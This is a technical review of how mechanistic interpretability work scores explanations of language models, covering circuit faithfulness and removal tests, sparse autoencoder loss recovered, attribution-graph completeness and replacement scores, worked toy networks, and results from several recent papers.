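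For the baseline, the researchers ran the model's two induction heads on unrelated text and left the rest of the model unchanged. This raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213 on prompts chosen because induction tends to help on them. The percentages are shares of this 0.053-nat gap, so they measure only what the induction heads contribute. This makes the test much harder to pass than one that sets 0 percent at the loss of a badly damaged model.

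Tested separately, the claim about values recovered 90 percent, the claim about keys 79 percent and the claim about queries 51 percent. All three together recovered 35 percent. The researchers then relaxed the account step by step:

| What the induction heads may use | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| Embeddings for queries and values, the previous-token head for keys | 35% |
| Also what the other first-layer heads typically pass on from the current or previous token | 62% |
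| The last three tokens for queries and keys | 76% |
| Also the full output of four first-layer heads, for queries and keys | 91% |
| The 76% version, with three of those heads treated as attending only to the current token when forming queries | 86% |

They preferred the last version to the one that scored 91 percent, because letting four heads through without restriction explains little about what those heads do. The three heads in the last row mostly attend to copies of the current token, and in the first layer a copy gives the head the same information as the token itself. Treating these heads as attending only to the current token is a definite claim about what they do, though it lowers the score by 5 points.

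A few months later, a researcher who had helped develop Redwood Research's method wrote that they no longer knew what such numbers meant. They would have been sympathetic to the view that an explanation scoring 95 percent was basically correct, but they couldn't tell whether the explanations with lower scores were good enough for practical purposes or so incomplete as to be almost useless.

### The same score for sparse autoencoders

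For sparse autoencoders, researchers usually compare the loss with the reconstruction in place to the loss under zero ablation:

loss recovered = (L_zero − L_reconstruction) / (L_zero − L_model)

Loss recovered has the same form as a circuit's normalised faithfulness, with loss in place of the task score. L_zero can be very high because zero ablation also removes constants.

Suppose a model has a loss of 3.0 nats per token on ordinary text, and 3.3 when a reconstruction replaces the output of one MLP block. If replacing that output with its average gives a loss of 3.5, the reconstruction recovers (3.5 − 3.3)/(3.5 − 3.0), or 40 percent. If replacing it with zero gives a loss of 9.0, the same reconstruction recovers (9.0 − 3.3)/(9.0 − 3.0), or 95 percent. The reconstruction raises the model's loss by the same 0.3 nats per token in both cases.

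OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reported that an autoencoder with 16 million features recovered 98.2 percent of GPT-4's loss relative to zero ablation. With the reconstruction in place, however, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10 percent of its compute. Loss falls slowly as training compute grows, so the last 2 percent of the wide gap between the zero-ablation loss and the original loss can represent most of what a large model learned.

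In 2025, the benchmark *SAEBench* compared more than 200 sparse autoencoders and found that gains on such proxy measures do not reliably improve performance in practical uses. One design, which nests smaller sets of features inside larger ones, scored slightly worse on the usual measures but separated concepts much better.

*Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports reconstruction error directly, as the fraction of variance unexplained. This is the average squared error of the reconstruction divided by the variance of the original activations. The baseline for this measure is a method that always outputs the average activation, which scores 100 percent. The paper's best method leaves 27 percent of the variance unexplained in Qwen3-8B-Base, a 36-layer language model.

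That figure is an average over layers that differ greatly. When Zhuo and colleagues gave every layer the same number of active features, the unexplained fraction was under 4 percent in the last layer and over 40 percent in layers 15 to 19. Moving features to the harder layers lowered their unexplained fraction by only 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points. An explanation that depends on the middle layers therefore leaves much more unexplained than the average figure would lead a reader to expect.

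The advantage of measuring loss is that it shows whether the missing part matters to the model's predictions, which unexplained variance does not measure. Neither score shows that the features are the right ones. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reviews theoretical results in which training for accurate reconstruction may not recover the intended features.

### Attribution graphs and error nodes

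Ameisen and colleagues call their single-prompt graphs attribution graphs. The features in these graphs come from a cross-layer transcoder, a network trained separately to imitate the model's MLP blocks. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

If the transcoder simply replaces the MLP blocks, small errors build up from layer to layer. The largest transcoder for an 18-layer model produced the same top prediction as the original model on only half of the test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80 percent confidence, which excluded the easiest cases.

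To explain a given prompt, the researchers therefore fix the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values in the original model on that prompt. They also add error nodes to restore the part of each MLP block's output that the transcoder missed.

With both changes in place, the contributions to every feature add up exactly. A feature's pre-activation is the number it computes from the residual stream before a threshold determines whether it is active. It is a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream. The stream is itself a sum of token embeddings, outputs of earlier features, error nodes and whatever the attention heads have moved from other positions. Once the attention patterns and normalisation factors are fixed, the heads only copy and rescale in a linear way. Each source therefore adds a separate term:

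hₜ = Σₛ aₛ × wₛₜ

Here hₜ is the pre-activation of feature t, aₛ is the activation of source s, and wₛₜ is the strength of the connection between them on this prompt. For embeddings and error nodes, aₛ is 1. Each term is the weight of one edge in the graph.

Like the sum rule for attributions, this equation holds by construction. Suppose a feature has a pre-activation of 2.0. It might receive 1.5 from other features, 0.4 from a token and 0.1 from error nodes, or it might receive 0.1 from other features, 0.4 from a token and 1.5 from error nodes. The edges add up to 2.0 in both cases, but in the second case most of the sum comes from error nodes, which nobody can interpret. Even if a transcoder always output zero, the edges into the model's logits would still add up, because the error nodes would carry the entire output of every MLP block.

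### The completeness and replacement scores

Because the sums are always exact, the researchers need another way to measure how much a graph leaves unexplained. They take the absolute value of every edge, so that positive and negative contributions cannot cancel, and rescale the edges into each node to add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its edges. A node's influence is the total strength of all paths from that node to the output. If the matrix A contains the rescaled edges, then

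B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

contains the total strength of the paths between every pair of nodes. When a graph includes several possible next tokens, the researchers average the influence on each, weighted by its probability.

The **replacement score** is the share of the influence on the output that traces back through features to the prompt's tokens rather than to error nodes. Error nodes have no inputs, so every path traced backward from the output ends at either a token or an error node. The score is therefore the combined influence of the token embeddings.

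The **completeness score**, the weighted share of input edges that do not come from error nodes, has this formula:

completeness = Σₜ Iₜ(1 − εₜ) / Σₜ Iₜ

Iₜ is the influence of node t, and εₜ is the share of its input that comes from error nodes. The sums include the features and the output, and the output's influence is set to 1.

In a hypothetical graph with a single feature, the output gets 80 percent of its input from the feature and 20 percent from an error node. The feature gets half of its input from tokens and half from another error node. The only path from the tokens to the output has a strength of 0.8 × 0.5, so the replacement score is 0.40. The completeness score is (1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5)/(1 + 0.8), or about 0.67. It gives the graph credit for identifying the feature that drives the output, although half of the feature's input is unexplained. Ameisen and colleagues call this "partial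 credit" and say that the replacement score rewards complete explanations.

The two scores can therefore lead to different conclusions about the same methods. On one prompt, the cross-layer transcoder's graph had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61, while a graph built from a separate transcoder for each layer scored 0.78 and 0.37. Most of the difference in replacement scores probably comes from path length, since each extra step can add error. On another prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the per-layer ones. If 80 percent of the influence survives each of 2.3 steps, about 60 percent remains, and if 78 percent survives each of 3.7 steps, about 40 percent remains. These rough estimates are close to both replacement scores.

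Later transcoders for small models score higher. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for building these graphs, reports a completeness of about 0.95 and a replacement score of about 0.8 on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. The transcoders explain only 70 to 80 percent of the variance in the MLP outputs, so a completeness of 0.95 doesn't mean they miss only 5 percent of the model's activity. The completeness score also counts embeddings as explained and gives little weight to nodes that hardly affect the output.

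#### What counts as unexplained

A full attribution graph is far too large to read, so researchers prune it. If pruned nodes count as errors, the completeness score shows what this costs. Ameisen and colleagues give the figures for one prompt, in which the model completes an acronym:

| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
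| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

The simplified diagrams in their case studies are smaller still. The researchers deliberately did not score them because the diagrams often omit necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features that indicate that the prompt is a maths problem.

*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) applies the same two scores to graphs in which related features have been merged into groups. Only edges from grouped features count toward completeness, so an ungrouped feature lowers the score just as an error node does. Completeness scores from these graphs are not comparable with those from unpruned graphs.

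A perfect score is also easy to get. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) builds graphs from the model's own neurons and notes that the full set has a replacement score of 1.0, because the neurons reproduce the output of the MLP blocks exactly. As with circuits, the score is informative only alongside the number of units. With 10 to 100 active units, one family of transcoders scored higher than the neurons and another did not.

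Some omissions do not affect either score because they create no error nodes. The graphs take attention patterns as given, so they show what information moved between positions but not why. In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, the prompt mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt". The graph traces the prediction "Sally" back to the earlier "Sally" but does not show that the model attended to it because it followed "Aunt". The graphs also leave out inactive features by default, although an answer can depend on a feature being suppressed.

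Error nodes can hide the most important part of a computation. In one example, a model refused a malware request written with scrambled spelling. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal.

### Why mechanistic faithfulness needs its own test

With the error nodes in place, the local replacement model exactly reproduces the original's activations and outputs on the prompt it was built for, but it may compute them differently. Ameisen and colleagues compare it to a Taylor approximation, which equals a function at one point and departs from it further away. Each error node is a fixed number with no inputs, so it stays the same when a researcher changes an early feature, although the transcoder's actual error would probably change.

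The researchers therefore change features in both models and compare the effects, calling the degree of agreement mechanistic faithfulness. One layer after a change, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies grew considerably over later layers. The graphs were more reliable for identifying which features affect which others. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the first.

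A transcoder can improve a graph's score by departing from the original model's mechanism. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer transcoders show a path of seven steps in which features for Copenhagen activate one another in turn. The cross-layer transcoder merges these into features in the first layer. The shorter path is easier to read and has fewer steps where error can enter. But the per-layer graph also shows features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other, which the cross-layer graph does not show. If the original model works that way, the cross-layer graph describes it less accurately, even though it has less unexplained error.

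Larger transcoders produced graphs with higher completeness and replacement scores. In the perturbation tests, however, they were slightly worse at predicting the direction of the effects and clearly worse at predicting their magnitude.

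## Four small networks scored under each definition

Networks with two or three inputs are small enough to score by hand, and they show exactly where the definitions of completeness disagree. Take three networks with two inputs each:

OR(a, b) = min(1, a + b)

AND(a, b) = ReLU(a + b − 1)

ADDER(a, b) = (a + b)/2

Both inputs are 1 and the baseline is 0. Each input also serves as a component, and ablating it means setting it to 0. All three networks output 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 when both are 0. The outputs of the intact and fully ablated models therefore differ by 1, so the scores need no rescaling.

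### A circuit of one input

On the straight line from the baseline to the input, a and b both equal α, so their sum is 2α. In OR, the gradient for each input is 1 until α reaches 1/2 and 0 after that. In AND, it is 0 for the first half and 1 for the second. In ADDER, it is 1/2 throughout. The average gradient is 1/2 in all three networks, so integrated gradients gives each of them credits of (1/2, 1/2).

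Now suppose the circuit contains only a. Running only the circuit means feeding in (1, 0). The outputs, which are the faithfulness scores, are 1 for OR, 0 for AND and ½ for ADDER. Ablating the circuit means feeding in (0, 1). The networks are symmetric in a and b, so the removal scores are also 1, 0 and ½.

The all-subsets test has two cases here. If K is empty, it compares the circuit's output at (1, 0) with the model's at (1, 1), and the gaps are 0, 1 and ½. If K contains a, it compares (0, 0) with (0, 1), and the gaps are 1, 0 and ½. The largest gaps are therefore 1, 1 and ½.

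We can measure loss recovered using the squared distance from a target of 1 as the loss. The fully ablated model then has a loss of 1 and the intact model a loss of 0. The circuit's losses in the three networks are 0, 1 and ¼, so it recovers all, none and three quarters of the gap. If a is a token embedding and b an error node, the graph completeness score is ½ in all three networks, because a supplies half of the sum that determines the output.

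| | OR | AND | ADDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | (½, ½) | (½, ½) | (½, ½) |
| Faithfulness of {a} (1 is perfect) | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| Removal score of {a} (0 is perfect) | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| Largest incompleteness of {a} (0 is perfect) | 1 | 1 | ½ |
| Minimality: effect of removing a from {a} | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| Loss recovered by {a} | 1 | 0 | ¾ |
| Graph completeness score with b as an error node | ½ | ½ | ½ |

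In the OR network, the circuit reproduces the model perfectly but has the worst possible removal score. In the AND network, it has a perfect removal score but produces nothing by itself. The circuit fails the all-subsets test in both. The attributions are identical throughout, so they can't be used to tell the networks apart.

OR gets a different attribution if the path switches a on first and then b. The output rises from 0 to 1 when a switches on and stays at 1 when b does, so the credits are (1, 0). They add up to 1, as the sum rule requires, but b gets no credit even though b alone would have been enough to turn the output on. A researcher who built a circuit from the inputs with nonzero credit would leave b out.

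Philosophers call this situation overdetermination. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, repeats a standard example in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same time. Either rock alone would shatter the bottle, so it still breaks if one of them doesn't throw. Removing causes one at a time therefore identifies neither throw as a cause.

### The majority network

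The fourth network has three inputs and outputs 1 if at least two of them are on:

MAJORITY(a, b, c) = min(1, ReLU(a + b + c − 1))

Integrated gradients gives each input a credit of ⅓. Take the circuit {a, b}:

| Ablated from both | Circuit {a, b} | Full model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 |
| a | 0 | 1 |
| b | 0 | 1 |
| a and b | 0 | 0 |

The circuit {a, b} outputs 1 on its own, so its faithfulness is 1. Removing it from the model leaves only c, which is not a majority, so its removal score is 0. The circuit is also minimal, since it stops working if either input is removed. Most later papers report faithfulness and the removal score, and this circuit does well on both. But it omits c, which matters just as much as a and b. The omission shows up only when K, the set removed from both the model and the circuit, is {a} or {b}. The model still has two inputs on and outputs 1, while the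 circuit has one and outputs 0.

Unlike the dormant backup in Niels and Iván's two-step example, c is fully active in the normal run and has the same role as the other two inputs. Leaving out an active input can therefore produce misleadingly perfect scores, just as leaving out a dormant backup can.

### When effects add up

All these disagreements disappear if the effects of the components are additive, meaning that switching a component on changes the output by the same amount whatever else is on. Write eᵢ for the effect of component i. With only the components in a set S switched on, the output is

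m(S) = m(∅) + Σ eᵢ, summed over S

Let T be the total of all the effects, which equals m(M) − m(∅), and assume it is not zero. Let p be the circuit's share of T. Then:

- Faithfulness is (m(C) − m(∅))/T, which is p.
- The removal score is (m(M∖C) − m(∅))/T, which is 1 − p.
- The incompleteness score is the same for every K. Ablating K subtracts the same effects from the circuit and the model, so the gap is always the absolute total of the omitted effects, |1 − p| × |T|.

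ADDER is the case p = ½. Integrated gradients also credits each component of an additive model with its own effect, so a circuit's faithfulness is the sum of its components' credits divided by T, and one measurement determines all the others.

Even here, a circuit can have perfect scores and still omit inputs that affect the output. Suppose a network outputs a + 5b − 5c, with all three inputs at 1. The output is 1, and so is the output of the circuit {a}. The circuit's faithfulness is 1, its removal score is 0, and its incompleteness is 0 for every K, because the omitted effects of 5 and −5 cancel. Yet ablating b alone changes the network's output from 1 to −4. The all-subsets test misses this because K never includes a component from outside the circuit. The attribution (1, 5, −5) shows both omitted inputs, so it is more informative here than any of the circuit scores.

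### Interactions

The extent to which the effects of the circuit and of the rest of the model fail to add up is their interaction:

I = m(M) − m(C) − m(M∖C) + m(∅)

Rearranging this gives

faithfulness + removal score = 1 − I/T

For the circuit {a}, I is −1 in OR, +1 in AND and 0 in ADDER, so the faithfulness and removal scores add up to 2, 0 and 1, respectively. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) reports faithfulness alongside a score called kill, which is 1 minus the removal score. Faithfulness and kill are equal if the effects are additive, so any difference between them is a sign of interaction.

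However, equality does not prove that the effects are additive. In the majority network, I is 1 − 1 − 0 + 0 = 0 for the circuit {a, b} because the interactions offset each other. A theorem in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* by Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) splits the effect of ablating a set into the effects of its members and an interaction term for every pair and larger group. In the majority network, each input alone contributes 0, so ablating the inputs one at a time would show no effect. Each of the three pairs contributes 1 and the group of three contributes −2, which gives a total effect of 1 for ablating all three inputs.

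The same paper relates interaction to two ways of patching a single component. Noising is resample ablation with a replacement value from a "corrupted" prompt. Denoising starts from the corrupted run and restores the component's normal value. In the small networks, the baseline serves as the corrupted prompt. The effect of noising always equals the effect of denoising plus the interaction between the component and the routes that bypass it. In OR, noising *a* has no effect and denoising it has an effect of 1. In AND, the effects are reversed.

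Interactions are small when the two prompts are similar or when the later layers respond almost linearly. For subject-verb agreement, where the prompts differ in one word, noising and denoising ranked attention heads almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.996. On the indirect-object task, the correlation was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names and 0.509 when it used three unrelated names. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation fell as low as 0.15. The choice of prompts therefore partly determines whether the definitions agree.

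Benchmarks can also make the problem look smaller than it is. Researchers sometimes test circuit-finding methods on transformers compiled from short programs, whose correct circuits are known. In 99 of 129 such programs, the interactions were practically zero for every component and input pair. A method could do well on these and still fail on a trained model with many OR-like parts. It is less clear how common such parts are. Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that the effects of parallel causes in neural networks usually add together.

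### Sensitivity-n

The sum rule concerns only the removal of all the inputs at once. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) extends it to the removal of smaller sets of inputs. An attribution method satisfies sensitivity-n if, for every set of n inputs, their credits add up to the drop in output when all n are set to zero. If n is the total number of inputs, this is the sum rule with a zero baseline.

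In OR, removing either input changes nothing, so sensitivity-1 requires credits of 0 and 0, but sensitivity-2 requires credits that add up to 1. In AND, sensitivity-1 requires credits of 1 and 1, while sensitivity-2 still requires a total of 1. No pair of credits can satisfy both conditions in either network, but credits of ½ and ½ satisfy both in ADDER.

Ancona and colleagues compare five methods, including integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and removing one input at a time. They prove that these methods satisfy sensitivity-n for every n only if the model is linear, or behaves linearly on the task, in which case they all give the same credits. This is because sensitivity-1 already fixes every credit, so the conditions for larger sets can hold only if the effects of removing inputs are additive. For integrated gradients alone, it is enough that the model is a sum of nonlinear functions, each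 of a single input.

The published proof reaches the right conclusion, but one step is wrong: that a nonlinear model must violate sensitivity-1 or sensitivity-2. For a three-way OR, min(1, a + b + c), with all inputs on, giving each input zero credit satisfies both conditions because removing one or two inputs leaves the output at 1. Only sensitivity-3 fails, because removing all three inputs lowers the output to 0 while their credits still sum to zero.

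Multiplication causes the same problem as AND, because x₁x₂ and AND are equal when the inputs are 0 or 1. The version of DeepLIFT that Ancona and colleagues analyse can break even the sum rule. Their example is ReLU(x₁ − 1) × ReLU(x₂). At (2, 1), with a zero baseline, the output rises from 0 to 1, but DeepLIFT credits each input with 1, for a total of 2. Integrated gradients gives ¾ and ¼, which add up to 1.

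No method can satisfy every version of the condition on a nonlinear model, so Ancona and colleagues measured how closely each one came. They removed random sets of inputs to image and text models and correlated the change in output with the sum of the removed inputs' credits. For credits computed by removing one input at a time, the correlation was perfect for single inputs and weakened as the sets grew. Integrated gradients better captured the joint effect of many inputs. On a shallow classifier of film reviews, all the methods agreed and were accurate for almost every set size, which suggests that the classifier was nearly linear.

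### Which gates each intervention finds

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* applies the distinction between OR, AND and ADDER to edges. When several components feed into the same later one, their edges form an AND, OR or ADDER gate, depending on how ablating some of them changes the later component's effect on the output. The paper's main theoretical result is that noising and denoising both recover every edge of ADDER gates, but only noising does so for AND gates and only denoising for OR gates. *How to use and interpret activation patching* had already made the point about AND and OR with a three-component example.

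How much of an OR gate noising finds depends on the search method:

- Greedy search removes edges one at a time and leaves out those that made no difference. It discards the first edge of a two-edge OR gate, after which the second one matters, so it keeps one edge. The order of the search determines which.
- Gradient estimates measure each edge with all the others switched on, so they find neither.
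- Learned masks also keep one edge, because a faithful circuit needs one and the penalty on size removes the other.

Most search methods use noising, so their circuits tend to be faithful but to leave out redundant edges. The paper derives from this that the smallest perfectly faithful circuit has every AND and ADDER edge plus one edge from each OR gate, and that the smallest circuit that scores perfectly on the removal test has every OR and ADDER edge plus one edge from each AND gate.

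An example in the paper combines the gates. A₁ and A₂ feed an AND gate, A₃ and A₄ feed an OR gate, and the output is the sum of the two gates, which is 2 when everything is on. Dividing by 2 gives these scores:

| Circuit | Faithfulness | Removal score | Largest incompleteness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A₁, A₂, A₃ | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| A₁, A₃, A₄ | ½ | 0 | ½ |
| All four | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The paper proposes running any search in both directions, which at most doubles the cost. Edges that only noising finds count as AND edges, edges that only denoising finds count as OR edges, and edges that both find count as ADDER edges. The researchers tried this on GPT-2 small with three tasks and three search methods. The table gives the model's accuracy on the indirect-object task after they removed a circuit of 1,000 edges, so lower is better:

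| Search method | Noising | Denoising | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC (greedy search) | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| EAP (gradient estimates) | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Edge Pruning (learned masks) | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

Denoising alone accounts for most of the improvement, but it gives less faithful circuits, which is the reason to combine it with noising. The combined circuits are about as faithful as those from noising alone, and clearly more faithful with EAP. They also varied less between random seeds, as expected if noising picks arbitrarily among the edges of OR gates. In a small experiment on harmful answers, removing the combined circuit reduced a model's accuracy at reproducing them from 93 to 13 percent. Removing the circuits found by standard EAP and standard Edge Pruning left it at 29 and 31 percent, respectively.

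The evidence that the edges really form such gates is weaker. Removing one of two AND edges nearly eliminated the gate's effect, removing one of two OR edges hardly changed it, and removing one of two ADDER edges roughly halved it. But the labels come from measuring how much single edges matter in the two directions, which nearly guarantees this pattern. The roles of the heads in the indirect-object circuit are better evidence, because the labelling procedure did not use them. AND gates mostly joined heads with different roles, while OR gates mostly joined heads with the same role. The proportions of the three gates depended heavily on the search method, so they are a poor guide to GPT-2 small itself.

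The paper acknowledges that other gates may exist, such as XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one input is on. With both inputs on, ablating either one changes the output from 0 to 1, and so does restoring either one when starting from the baseline. The procedure therefore finds both edges in both directions and labels them ADDER, although their effects do not add.

The combined search fails on the majority network. Ablating or restoring a single input changes nothing, so gradient estimates would find no edges in either direction. A greedy search that starts with input a discards it and keeps b and c, whether it uses noising or denoising. The combined circuit is therefore {b, c}, labelled ADDER. It gets perfect faithfulness and removal scores even though it is missing a.

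The paper also measured how much the all-subsets test's score varies when the subsets are chosen at random. With five random subsets, the standard deviation of the incompleteness score for circuits from the three standard methods was between 1.5 and 1.8, about as large as the score itself. For the removal test, it was at most 0.13. This stability is useful, but the removal test is consistently misleading in the majority network.

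### Which definitions imply which others

For exact scores, these relations hold whenever T is not zero:

| A perfect result on | Guarantees | Does not guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| All-subsets test | Faithfulness of 1 (K is empty) and a removal score of 0 (K is the whole circuit) | That every relevant component is included: {a} in a + 5b − 5c |
| Faithfulness | – | A removal score of 0: {a} in OR |
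| Removal test | – | Faithfulness of 1: {a} in AND |
| Faithfulness and the removal test together | – | The all-subsets test: {a, b} in the majority network |
| Sum rule | – | Any property of a circuit |
| Sensitivity-n for every n | The sum rule and additive effects, so the three circuit tests agree | That a given circuit passes them: {a} in ADDER |
| Loss recovered | – | The same output: 0.8 and 1.2 are equally far from a target of 1 |

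The all-subsets test is more powerful in networks where switching a component on never lowers the output. In these networks, a circuit that passes with no error includes every component that can affect the output. When any set S of circuit components is on, adding any set D of omitted components gives an output at least as high as with S alone, and at most as high as with S and all the omitted components. The test requires these two limits to be equal, so adding D makes no difference. OR, AND, ADDER and the majority network all meet the condition. GPT-2 small does not, because its Negative Name Movers lower the score.

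If such a network also outputs only 0 or 1, a circuit passes the removal test exactly when it shares a component with every faithful circuit. Otherwise, removing it would leave some faithful circuit intact. In OR, {a} fails because {b} is also faithful. In the majority network, any two of the three inputs form a faithful circuit, and {a, b} passes because it overlaps with every such pair. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) establish a duality between circuits and small "blocking" subgraphs, and use it to find circuits with stronger guarantees of minimality.

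They distinguish four grades of minimality for a faithful circuit. Their example has six parts that output x₂, x₁, x₁, x₁ ⊕ x₂, x₁ ⊕ x₂ and 0. Combining all six with XOR (⊕) gives x₂.

- A circuit is quasi-minimal if removing at least one of its components makes it unfaithful. All six parts together qualify, although the last one does nothing.
- It is locally minimal if removing any single component does so. The first three parts qualify, even though removing the second and third together is harmless.
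- It is subset-minimal if removing any set of components does so. The second and fourth parts qualify, because x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) is x₂.
- It is cardinally minimal if no smaller faithful circuit exists. Here that is the first part alone.

Each grade implies the ones listed before it. Wang and colleagues' criterion is more lenient than local minimality because it allows other components to be ablated first. In OR, only {a, b} passes the all-subsets test, but it is not locally minimal, so no circuit for OR would meet a definition that required both.

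## What recent studies found when they applied these tests

Nobody can work out the correct circuit of a large language model by hand, so researchers judge from ablation scores whether a circuit leaves anything out. Two papers from 2026 combine an exact sum with ablation tests, and several other recent studies examine how reliable a good score is.

### An attribution rule that conserves the total

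Arora and colleagues looked for the neurons responsible for subject-verb agreement, using sentence pairs from Marks and colleagues. They worked mainly with Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 100 times as many parameters as Pythia-70M. They repeated their comparison between neurons and sparse autoencoder features on two Gemma 2 models. For each of the four sentence structures, they averaged each neuron's attribution over 300 sentence pairs, took the neurons with the highest averages as the circuit, and scored the circuit on 40 new pairs.

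The attribution rule RelP simplifies the model before taking gradients. It holds attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values on the current input, as the attribution graphs of Ameisen and colleagues do. For these parts of the model, multiplying activations by gradients then gives credits that add up to the right total.

The MLP blocks of recent models need a further correction, because they multiply two quantities that both depend on the block's input. If a block squares its input, an input of 3 gives an output of 9 and a gradient of 6, so the input gets a credit of 3 × 6, or 18, which is twice the output. The credit would double at every such block, so a path through five of them would get 32 times its proper share. RelP halves the gradient at each of these multiplications, which brings the credit in the example back to 9. Arora and colleagues prove that the total credit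 then stays the same from layer to layer, a property they call completeness.

With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and a near-perfect removal score, which the paper also calls completeness. Integrated gradients needed more neurons to reach the same scores, and it needed ten gradient calculations where RelP needed one.

The conserved total may not be the cause of this improvement. RelP halves some gradients and holds the other factors fixed, while integrated gradients does neither, so the comparison changes both at once. The total was also inexact in the experiments that produced the 200-neuron result, because they used the partner sentence as the baseline and the proof assumes a baseline of zero. For example, if the squaring block receives 1 on the partner sentence and 3 on the current one, its output rises by 8, but the halved gradient gives the input a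 credit of (3 − 1) × 3, or 6. RelP also did better than integrated gradients with a baseline of zero, where the proof applies, so its advantage does not seem to depend on whether the total is exact.

A circuit is chosen by how the credits rank the neurons, so doubling every credit would break the sum rule but leave the circuit unchanged. Halving may still help because the errors it corrects differ between neurons. The influence of early neurons passes through more MLP blocks than that of late ones. Without the correction, the early neurons' inflated credits could push late neurons that matter more out of the circuit.

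A fairer test of the sum would use conductance, a 2019 extension of integrated gradients to a model's internal parts. Conductance tracks the internal activations as the input moves from its baseline to its actual value. Its credits for all the activations at one depth add up to the change in output, and this requires no simplification of the model. Arora and colleagues call it arguably the most principled extension and regret that recent benchmarks leave it out. The variant they compared with RelP moves a neuron's own activation instead of the input. In the formula as they write it, each neuron's credit is the effect of changing that neuron alone, and these effects need not add up to the change in output when neurons interact.

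They also scored the connections among the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons. About 100,000 connections gave a faithfulness above 80 percent "while maintaining high completeness". A high completeness score is bad on their scale, so "high" must mean "good" here.

Circuits with good scores were still hard to understand. When the model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the method selected 257 neurons. The researchers picked 23 of these with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups. For five of the six groups, strengthening or weakening the group changed the model's top answer. The researchers acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

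### An exact account of the answer and a separate test

Gao and Gao treat the sum and the circuit test separately. In their account, some heads attach the class of each example sentence to the label that follows it. At the end of the prompt, about ninety "reader" heads find the labels whose class matches the new sentence and copy them. About two dozen "brake" heads counteract the label seen most recently. They tested this account in three models with three to four billion parameters. Figures are for Qwen3-4B unless otherwise noted.

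The readers appear much less important in the sum than in the ablations. On prompts with twelve examples, the average margin is 0.68 nats. The sum attributes 0.66 of this to attention in the last six layers and only 0.14 to attention in the nine layers before them, where most of the readers are. Yet ablating twenty readers on new prompts lowered the margin by 0.74 nats, while ablating twenty random heads from the same layers raised it by 0.02. The results differ because the sum assigns the effect to whichever part writes to the answer last, and the readers mostly pass information to later parts.

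Gao and Gao discount a second exact result for a similar reason. Swapping the two labels throughout a prompt reverses the right answer. They copied the attention keys and values at the label positions from the swapped prompt at every layer, and this reproduced the change in margin exactly. They prove that this would happen in any transformer, even an untrained one, so the match is a check on their software and not evidence about the circuit.

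They also repeated their ablation test of the 79-head circuit with other sets of heads left running. These are the resulting margins in nats:

| Heads left running | Symbols as labels | Rare words as labels |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.55 | 1.14 |
| 79-head circuit | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| About 79 random heads | −0.10 | 0.16 |
| None | −0.14 | 0.19 |
| 189-head circuit | 1.44 | 2.40 |
| 189 random heads | −0.09 | 0.16 |

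Gao and Gao report that the 79 heads keep about 60 percent of the margin with both kinds of label, but their table gives 59 percent for rare words and 49 percent for symbols. If the margin with no heads running is taken as zero, the shares are 51 and 59 percent, respectively. The random sets of heads from the same layers do about as badly as no heads at all, so the circuit's score is not simply due to its size.

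The circuit of 189 heads outperforms the intact model. Gao and Gao call it complete within the layers where the mechanism operates, because removing the remaining heads there no longer hurts performance. However, it is less faithful than the 79-head circuit by Wang and colleagues' definition, because its gap to the model is 0.89 nats with symbols and 1.26 with rare words, compared with 0.28 and 0.47 for the smaller circuit. It therefore fails the all-subsets test, which includes the case where K is empty. Removing the remaining heads raises the margin, so they belong in an explanation of how strongly the model prefers the right answer, though perhaps not in an explanation of what produces it.

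The removal test does not detect these heads. In the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-4B, ablating the 189 heads lowered the margin by 0.61 nats with symbols and 1.00 with rare words. Ablating every head lowered it by 0.60 and 1.00, so the removal score is almost exactly 0. Yet the 189 heads alone again did better than the intact model on average, by 0.43 and 1.29 nats, although both confidence intervals include zero. Brakes outside the circuit would explain both results, because they have nothing left to suppress once the readers are gone.

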